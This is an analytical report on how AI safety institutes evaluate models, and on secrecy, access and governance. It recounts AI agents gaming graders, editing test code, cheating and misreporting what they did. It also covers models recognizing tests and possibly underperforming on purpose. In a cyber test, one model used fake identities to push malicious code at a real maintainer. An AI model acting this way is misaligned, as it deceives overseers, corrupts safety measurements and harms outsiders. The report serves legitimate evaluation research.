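A joint assessment that reports one agreed set of figures, such as the one for Kimi K3, does not show how often evaluators would disagree. To measure that, each team would have to run the same test separately and compare results before discussing them. NIST did this for TREC by having extra assessors judge the same documents, which allowed Voorhees to show that rankings remained stable despite the assessors' disagreements.

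Evaluators can also disagree because they use the same word for different things. In September 2026, the private testing company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could threaten real systems but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every run that finished. Irregular may have set a higher standard for "hardened", or AISI may have given the model more time. Until evaluators agree on what such terms mean, a government that receives both reports cannot tell whether they conflict.

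## Test-takers that cheat or recognize a test

The success rates that AISI and CAISI publish are informative only if the models solved the tasks roughly as the designers intended. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can often find another way, and it may also recognize that it is being tested. The older programs did not face either problem, at least not in this form.

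### Contamination, cheating and evaluation awareness

Contamination means that test items got into the training data before the test. Cheating happens during the test, when the system gets its score in a way the evaluator did not intend. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it spoils a result if it changes the model's behavior.

Suppose a model is tested on repairing a fault in a program. A contaminated model reproduces a published repair that was in its training data. A cheating model looks up the repair during the test or disables the check that would have exposed the fault. A test-aware model infers that the program will probably never be used, and works more or less carefully than it would for a customer. New test items would prevent the contamination, but a model could still exploit a loophole in the scoring program or recognize the test.

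Contamination did occur in the older programs, as in the 1988 speech test, but their systems had no means of cheating. A speaker recognizer took in recordings and returned a decision and a score, and it processed NIST's recordings like any others. People did all the adapting, by tuning their systems between tests, and any cheating would also have been done by people.

The closest a system came to cheating was exploiting artifacts in the data. Mahoney and Chan's crude detector did this, but it applied one fixed rule to every packet, so a researcher could find the flaw by studying the data. An agent may take a different route on each attempt, so the evaluator has to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during a run, to find out how it got its score.

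### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reported what CAISI had found in the transcripts of its past tests. It defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of their instructions.

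Suppose model A solves 52 of 100 tasks properly and 8 by cheating, while model B solves 55 properly. A leads 60 to 55. If the evaluator counts the eight cases as failures, B leads 55 to 52, but that may be unfair to A, which might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. The evaluator cannot rank the two models until it closes the loopholes and runs the eight tasks again.

CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer. This counts as cheating here, despite the name, because it happens during the test. In "grader gaming", a model satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the task.

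CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the transcripts and flag suspicious runs. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. This removed false alarms but could not recover cases the tool had missed, so the rates below are lower limits.

| Test | What the models did | Models | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
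| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the software, with the fault already fixed | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Produced the required effect on a server without using the intended flaw | Five models, including Opus 4 and o3 | 4.8% |

The averages understate the problem for some models. On SWE-bench Verified, each of five models attempted 498 tasks once, so o4-mini's five cases were 0.2% of all transcripts but 1% of its own. CAISI also used 40 puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. If GPT-5 had attempted each puzzle once, its three cases would have accounted for 7.5 percentage points of its score. The number of attempts varied between models, so the real effect may have been smaller.

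The CVE-Bench result mostly reflects faults in the test. The test had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. In some cases the scoring program checked only whether a server had stopped responding, so a model could pass by crashing it in any way. The evaluator can repair the tasks, as it can with an artifact. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several such loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes.

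CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models it checked on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test code on at least one task. The edits didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. This defense takes little effort and works even if nobody notices the edits.

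Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI cites researchers at Scale AI, a private company, who caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When they blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests. Any success on these must be cheating, so nobody has to spot the trick in a transcript. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This rate is a poor guide to cheating on ordinary tests, where a model can also succeed honestly, but it suggests that a task with a mistake in it may provoke a lot of cheating.

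Hamin and Edelman recommend three practices:

- Evaluators should review transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help people cover more of them.
- They should close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the instructions.
- For each benchmark, they should agree on what tools and access a model may have.

The last recommendation resembles the Bureau of Standards' decision in the 1980s to require one spelling for every word. If one laboratory allows internet access and another does not, their scores on the same benchmark can't be compared. Clear rules also help an evaluator distinguish a model that misunderstood the task from one that ignored its instructions.

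### AISI's study of five models

Britain's institute, AISI, published its own study in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a model taking a shortcut to its goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, so its count includes failed attacks on the scoring system, which leave the score valid and would not meet CAISI's definition.

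In the tasks, models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment by hacking, within set limits. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model monitored each run's actions and reasoning. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified.

All five models attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

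| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The order of the three OpenAI models could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more of their attempts.

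AISI saw no clear relation between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. But five models from two companies are weak evidence about a trend, and the researchers who built impossible tests found that more capable models generally cheated more.

Asking the models was a poor way to detect cheating. They did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Reading their written reasoning helped only a little more. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action, and in some runs a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

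People review the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any of them. These rates therefore do not mean that its published scores are 8% to 14% too high. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating reviewers can recognize. But review takes time, and the institutes had at most a week for Kimi K3. AISI warns that pressure for quick results could make thorough checking difficult. It also reports that cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent evaluator METR.

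Reviewing may also get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The cyber test that reached real people

A few days after AISI published its cheating study, agents in one of its cyber tests began to act against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

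On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. They stopped the runs within about an hour and later found 19 unsanctioned actions, the earliest from July 25. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

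AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no monitor watched the runs as they happened. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough.

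The incident also shows how internet access can damage the measurements. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A standard error assumes that the runs are independent, but these were not. For the same reason, Mythos 5's figure of 9 runs in 43, or 21%, is a poor estimate of how often it would do such things elsewhere.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how AISI designs its tests and their environments. The design changes include checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route, which should also make cheating less likely. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according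 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By December 2, AISI was publishing results from its Zero Energy range, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

### What a test loses without the internet

Removing internet access makes a test safer but less realistic. An attacker can read documentation, download tools and look up known weaknesses, so a model that fails without the internet might succeed with it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues on behalf of private evaluators that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without controlled internet access, and that the test then does less to reduce the risk of misuse after release.

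Irregular also had an incident that July. OpenAI reports that someone accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and that its model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation. Deciding to remove internet access therefore protects outsiders only if the evaluator checks that the connection is closed.

Internet access can also make scores less valid on tests built from published puzzles, because the answers are online. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks offline and 55% online, and transcripts show that it looked up the answer in 6% of the online runs. Up to 6 of the 15 extra points come from cheating. The other 9 or more come from legitimate uses of the internet. An offline test would leave those points out, but an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do needs to count them.

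A compromise is to allow access only to approved sites, or to copy the parts of the internet that the task requires. AISI is building detailed network controls into its ranges for this purpose. The copy has to contain whatever a capable attacker would look for, which the evaluator may not know. Lincoln Laboratory had the same difficulty with its simulated traffic.

### Evaluation awareness and conclusions about behavior

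Leading models now often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Recognizing a test does relatively little to weaken a finding that a model has some ability. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into the Zero Energy network without the skill, whatever it believed about the network. Recognizing a test could help a model cheat if it knows where to find the answers, but reviewers can catch that by reading the transcripts. A high score without cheating is therefore still good evidence of ability. But a model that recognizes a test could also fail on purpose, which gives a government that wants to rule out a dangerous ability one more reason to distrust a low score.

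Conclusions about behavior are more vulnerable, because they concern what a model will do when the consequences are real. A model that behaves well only in tests it recognizes will produce the same results in those tests as a model that always behaves well. Suppose a model would take a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real jobs but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of test runs. In 500 runs, the evaluator should expect one shortcut instead of 25, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. More runs would reveal that the behavior exists, but the measured rate would still be 25 times too low.

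This example is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may behave the same way regardless, so the 96% figure does not show that AISI's results are this misleading. But it does mean that AISI needs other evidence before it can assume that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

Bad behavior in a test is more informative, although one could object that a model has no reason to hold back if it thinks everyone involved is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this objection by rebuilding the July test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.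 The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The targets in the rebuilt test were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct there, though it reached it for bad reasons. In July, the same kind of reasoning had led it to target real people, so a model that too readily believes it is being tested can be dangerous when it is not.

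Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation, and either would produce the same good results. Newer models do not always look better. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

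An AISI experiment from April 2026 suggests that disguising a test is difficult. AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took some measures to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary use would be a better check, but for closed models the developers hold most of the records of ordinary use.

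## Who controls access, test items, methods and results

An evaluator must ask a developer for its records of ordinary use or for early access to an unreleased model. The developer can refuse or attach conditions, and in 2026 the US government began to set its own conditions. A program can be only partly open, though much of the debate that followed was about whether official tests should be open or secret.

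### Four things that can be open or closed

- Entry is open if anyone who accepts the rules can submit a system.
- Test items are open if people outside the evaluating body can see the questions, recordings or tasks.
- Methods are open if the evaluator publishes its rules, measures, settings and thresholds.
- Results are open if the evaluator publishes the scores and says which system got which.

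An evaluator can also open something late, or only to certain people. The table places the main programs on all four.

| Program | Entry | Test items | Methods | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA intrusion detection | Research groups | Sent to participants, then released | Partly published | Published |
| TREC | Any group that registers | Participants first, then everyone | Published | Published, with limits on their use |
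| NIST speaker recognition | Any team that meets the conditions | Participants first, then other researchers under license | Published in advance | Published, mostly without names |
| NIST face recognition | Any developer that sends a working program | Never released | Published | Published with names |
| AITE | Developers, as NIST's capacity allows | Never released | Partly published | Public leaderboard |
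| CAISI, to May 2026 | Private agreement, or none for open-weight models | Some public, some private | Published for the public assessments | Mostly private |
| AISI | Private agreement, or none for open-weight models | Some public, some private | Described in its reports | Published in part |
| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary, for models above a secret threshold | Classified | Unpublished, partly classified | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |

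The DARPA trials were weakest on methods, since McHugh could not find documentation for much of what the laboratory had done. NIST's face recognition tests are a useful comparison for the AI programs because NIST has withheld the photographs for years while publishing nearly everything else.

### What TREC and the speaker evaluations require

Every organization that takes part in TREC signs an agreement about how it may use the results, and TREC publishes the agreement's text. NIST (2024) set similar terms for that year's speaker recognition evaluation.

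| Rule | TREC | 2024 speaker evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any organization that registers and signs | Any team with at least one member that has succeeded in an earlier round or done reasonably well in NIST's online challenge |
| What participants disclose | What they did to get their results | Each system's components, training data, running time and memory use |
| Advertising | No advertisements, and no press releases to national or international media | No claims about rank or "winning", or that NIST endorses a product |
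| Comparison with named rivals | Not on individual tests, and only with a proper significance test | Only with the rival's written consent |
| Penalty | TREC may refuse future entries | NIST excludes the team until it commits to the rules |

TREC bans advertising its results, but it allows marketing leaflets and websites to mention them if the claims are accurate, name the measure and refer readers to the full proceedings. The organizers say they ban advertisements mainly because the scores do not describe products, since a company may enter a research prototype or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another. They also worry that misleading claims would discourage other groups from entering.

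The 2024 speaker evaluation was free to enter, but participants had to describe the systems they had built. Descriptions were due on November 1, and NIST released a team's scores a week later only if its description met the requirements, so teams had to decide how much to reveal before seeing their scores. Each team also had to send someone to the December workshop to present its system. In 1999, participants were only "expected" to attend, according to NIST's *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (1999), but by 2024 NIST excluded those who did not. TRECVID, TREC's sister program for video, similarly requires a paper from every group, according to its *Workshop Papers, Posters/Demos, and Copyright Forms*.

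NIST's summary charts for the speaker evaluation leave out the teams' names, though a team may identify itself. Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to fail with a risky method, but it also keeps buyers from finding out whose system did badly. That tradeoff is reasonable in a research program but would make little sense for an AI safety institute, because a government needs to know which model has a dangerous ability.

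Published data and results may go unstudied. In a call for papers, the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026 (2026) said that only preliminary results had been ready for the December 2024 workshop and that many later publications were just summaries. It asked researchers to study the data and results more deeply.

### Private agreements with AI developers

AI safety institutes negotiate terms with each developer, unlike TREC, whose terms are public and the same for everyone. The US institute signed its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier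 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements remained in force on updated terms.

NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new administration can therefore change what the center tests, and a developer can withdraw. Under the agreements, an AI developer gives the government a model in confidence, whereas a speaker recognition team had to tell the whole field how its system worked.

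### How many evaluations the public has seen

NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not say how many had been published, and accounts of that number differ.

CAISI has published five reports covering seven models. In late 2024, under its original name, it published two jointly with Britain's institute, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its first report under the current name, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, and NIST later published one on Kimi K2 Thinking. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on May 1, 2026, four days before the announcement. Even if NIST counts every model as a separate evaluation, more than 30 of the 40-odd evaluations were never made public.

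The halt that officials reportedly ordered in June therefore stopped only a small flow of reports. The published reports were also unrepresentative, because all three from 2025 and 2026 assessed Chinese models. NIST notes that the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The reports include American models for comparison, but the public learned almost nothing about what CAISI found in the unreleased models that companies had lent it.

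### The June order and the halt in publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

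The other was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public gets it. News accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before wider release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It gives the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

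A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no official text of the instruction is public. The Journal identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials, and linked the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

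Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also thought the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but its text has the director decide the threshold and leaves sharing to the three departments.

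Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and, within days, a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have made an exception to follow the AI Action Plan, but nobody has explained the decision publicly.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the center, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research by November. In August, Congress had begun asking why. Some public work on methods continues, including NIST's draft guide to studies of how much AI models help people.

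### The August framework

The departments met their August 1 deadline. Two days later, the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House has not released the framework itself, which is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

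In September a coalition from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller rival has to guess whether its model will be covered.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them. The government produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest redacted. The group said on September 15 that it would keep pressing for the framework itself and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further records. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

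### The dispute over British access

Britain's institute also depends on voluntary access, mostly to models from American companies. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some US organizations without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

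On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

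These accounts clearly show a company withholding only one model, Mythos 5.1, but some headlines went further. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and said Anthropic had refused for the second time in a month. The companies had launched those three models on September 22, so AISI could already use the public versions.

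The request resembles the June order, which lets the government see a model before other trusted partners do. This is voluntary under the order, but Anthropic had reason to cooperate because the administration had temporarily banned exports of an earlier Mythos model over the summer.

The administration then dropped the request, the Telegraph reported on October 11. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately replied to Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI would continue to test models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Narayan as "very confident" of access to the latest models but, when asked whether the arrangement would last, as saying that a country relying on another's technology must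 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI later reported results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so access did resume.

The interruption lasted only weeks, but an institute that can lose access this way has a reason to avoid offending developers or their governments. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened a finding. It published its study of cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models in July, while it depended on both companies.

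### What the case for secrecy covers

The best reason for secrecy is that leaked test items inflate scores. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a 300-task test, and 60 of the 300 leak into its training data. If it now gets all 60 right and half of the rest, its score rises from 50% to 60% although its ability has not changed. Replacing the items is slow and expensive. This justifies withholding the items and any description detailed enough to let a developer recreate them, but not the scores.

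Findings can also help attackers. When CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would build working attacks, it told criminals which free model to try, and Z.ai could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. Publishing a successful jailbreak would do more harm, because anyone could use it immediately. Evaluators therefore have good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, unfixed software flaws and step-by-step records of an attack, at least until someone has fixed the problem. The case for withholding overall scores is weaker, because attackers can try a public model themselves, while defenders can learn from the report what to prepare for. AISI published OpenAI's results on its Zero Energy range without publishing the network itself.

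Secrecy about thresholds has a separate justification, because a developer that knows exactly which score makes a model "covered" can train the model to score just below it. The government could still publish who makes the decision, what kinds of ability count, how long a review lasts and how it protects a developer's secrets. Most of this is already in the June order, and officials chose not to classify the framework, so it is hard to defend withholding the whole document on security grounds.

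None of these arguments supports keeping the rules of entry secret. A developer needs to know them in order to take part.

### What the case for publication covers

Outside researchers find errors that evaluators miss. Mahoney and Chan discovered the time-to-live artifact in DARPA's data, and Tavallaee and colleagues found the duplicate rows in the KDD Cup table. In a presentation on TREC's early years, Soboroff says that having many people look made bugs easier to find.

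Suppose each reader of a test has a 2% chance of noticing a certain fault. The chance that at least one reader notices it is about 10% with five reviewers inside the government and 98% with 200 independent readers. Insiders probably know the test better, but even if each of the five had a 10% chance, together they would have only a 41% chance of finding the fault.

This case is clearest for methods. An outsider who knows the settings, the measure and the number of items can often tell whether a conclusion follows from the scores. Publishing methods early also limits what an evaluator can do to make the results look better. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST stated that CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not chosen them based on the results. Some of those benchmarks, including PortBench, had private items, so CAISI could publish its methods and results without revealing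 those items.

Publication also supports accountability. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes when only a few powerful people know the criteria and justifications. The same concern applies to results, because an official who can see all of them may release only the convenient ones. A public list showing only the date and type of each completed evaluation would expose such selection, and it could omit the names of unreleased models.

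The two cases conflict directly over test items. Mahoney and Chan needed the packets themselves to find the artifact; a description of the traffic would not have been enough. One answer is to release items after use, as TREC does every year. According to TREC, the whole conference, including its new Change Detection track, limited test data to participants until the 2026 cycle ended. AI tests stop being useful so quickly that an institute would soon have plenty to release. But questions about making toxic chemicals may still be dangerous after they stop being useful as a test, in which case the evaluator would have to let a few vetted outsiders inspect them instead.

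### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Even a well-documented test can favor whoever controls the evaluator. DARPA paid for much of the intrusion detection research and for the evaluation of that research. Good results would help justify its spending, although it also needed honest comparisons to decide what to fund next. There is no sign that DARPA changed any scores, and outsiders could use the released data to check the work.

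The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. Its leadership has also been unstable, and one director left in April after four days.

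A government can buy expertise from a company, as one did for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on October 28, 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the work, which began under a February 2025 research agreement. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts selected 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions.

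Scale then tested about 30 leading models, which on average answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a single score is about two points, so chance explains little of the gap between the average and the best score. More worryingly, models usually answered even the questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this pattern. These results do not show how much a novice would gain from a model.

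Scale keeps the questions private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Developers of closed models could still see the questions, because their servers receive them. Outsiders can't check the questions or the reference answers, so they have to trust Scale.

Scale is harder to trust because it builds evaluation tools for private companies as well as governments, so a developer whose model it tests may also be a customer. Meta, which develops its own models, also bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Scale says that interpreting the results and making policy are the government's job, but Scale still controls the questions, which largely determine the scores. CAISSI could reduce the problem by having other experts review a random sample of the questions and by running the models itself.

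A more ambitious remedy appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They propose a federal clearinghouse with four functions:

- It would oversee private firms that audit AI systems.
- It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
- It would pay for audits from fees that AI companies choose to contribute.
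- It would assign an auditor to each audit, so that the developer could not choose.

The last function addresses a weakness that exists even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a borderline safety problem, and each of ten auditors has a 20% chance of passing it. If their judgments are independent, a developer that can consult all ten privately and publish the most favorable report has an 89% chance of getting a pass, compared with 20% if it is assigned one auditor. The same effect gives a developer a false gain when it tries many versions of a system and reports the best.

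AISI and CAISI have tested many models themselves, though companies decide whether to provide unreleased ones. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore overstate the problem when they write that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors the companies select. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and so prefer private auditors under government oversight to an agency that does the testing. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure when deciding which auditors to accredit and assign.

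The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that expects a bad report can decline to pay, and if a few large companies supply most of the money, the clearinghouse has to keep them willing to pay. A compulsory fee would remove that leverage but would require a law. Neither kind of fee determines whether the public sees the audits, so Congress would also have to decide which results the clearinghouse must publish.

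## Whether the older programs are a guide for AI safety institutes

A federal clearinghouse would be a new institution, and nobody knows how well it would work. Copying programs that have lasted would be more cautious. NIST is already doing this with AITE, which tests AI models on hidden data, but it runs AITE through its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, separately from its AI safety institute, CAISI.

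The argument from precedent is that the AI safety institutes should do the same:

1. The long-lived programs, TREC and NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, gave valid results.
2. Their design and governance explain why.
3. The institutes' task is similar enough for the same choices to work.
4. The institutes should therefore copy those choices.

### What the older results were valid for

TREC and the speaker evaluations mainly supported relative claims (that one system is better than another). An absolute claim compares a system with a fixed standard. Examples are the claims that a recognizer makes few enough errors for a bank to use and that an AI model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

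TREC's relative claims are well supported. When Voorhees substituted other assessors' judgments, the systems' scores changed but their ranking hardly did. The speaker evaluations came closer to absolute claims, because NIST set a weight for each type of error and made developers choose a threshold in advance. A system with a lower weighted error than one that always answered no was of some use for searching calls like NIST's. But its error rate on those calls was a poor guide to how it would do on others, since errors more than doubled when a speaker changed languages. Neither program claimed to show that a system was fit for use.

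A ranking can survive faults that would ruin an absolute claim. Write system i's score as

Sᵢ = θᵢ + b + eᵢ

where θᵢ is its true level, b is an error that affects all systems equally, and eᵢ is an error particular to that system. A strict assessor, for example, lowers everyone's score and so contributes to b. The difference between two systems is

S_A − S_B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The shared error b cancels out. If the evaluator instead compares system A with a danger threshold c, it remains:

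S_A − c = (θ_A − c) + b + e_A

Adding test items reduces the random part of e_A but does nothing to b.

### A correct ranking that cannot rule out danger

Suppose a government considers a model dangerous if a determined attacker could get it to complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. An institute gives models A, B and C 400 equally difficult tasks each, with one attempt per task and a standard prompt. They complete 20%, 30% and 40%. Each 10-point gap is about three standard errors, so the ranking is reliable, and all three scores are well below 50%.

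But an attacker can write better prompts, add tools and try again. Suppose this multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor.

| Model | Score in the test | Attacker doubles the odds | Attacker multiplies the odds by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| B | 30% | 46% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 57% | 77% |

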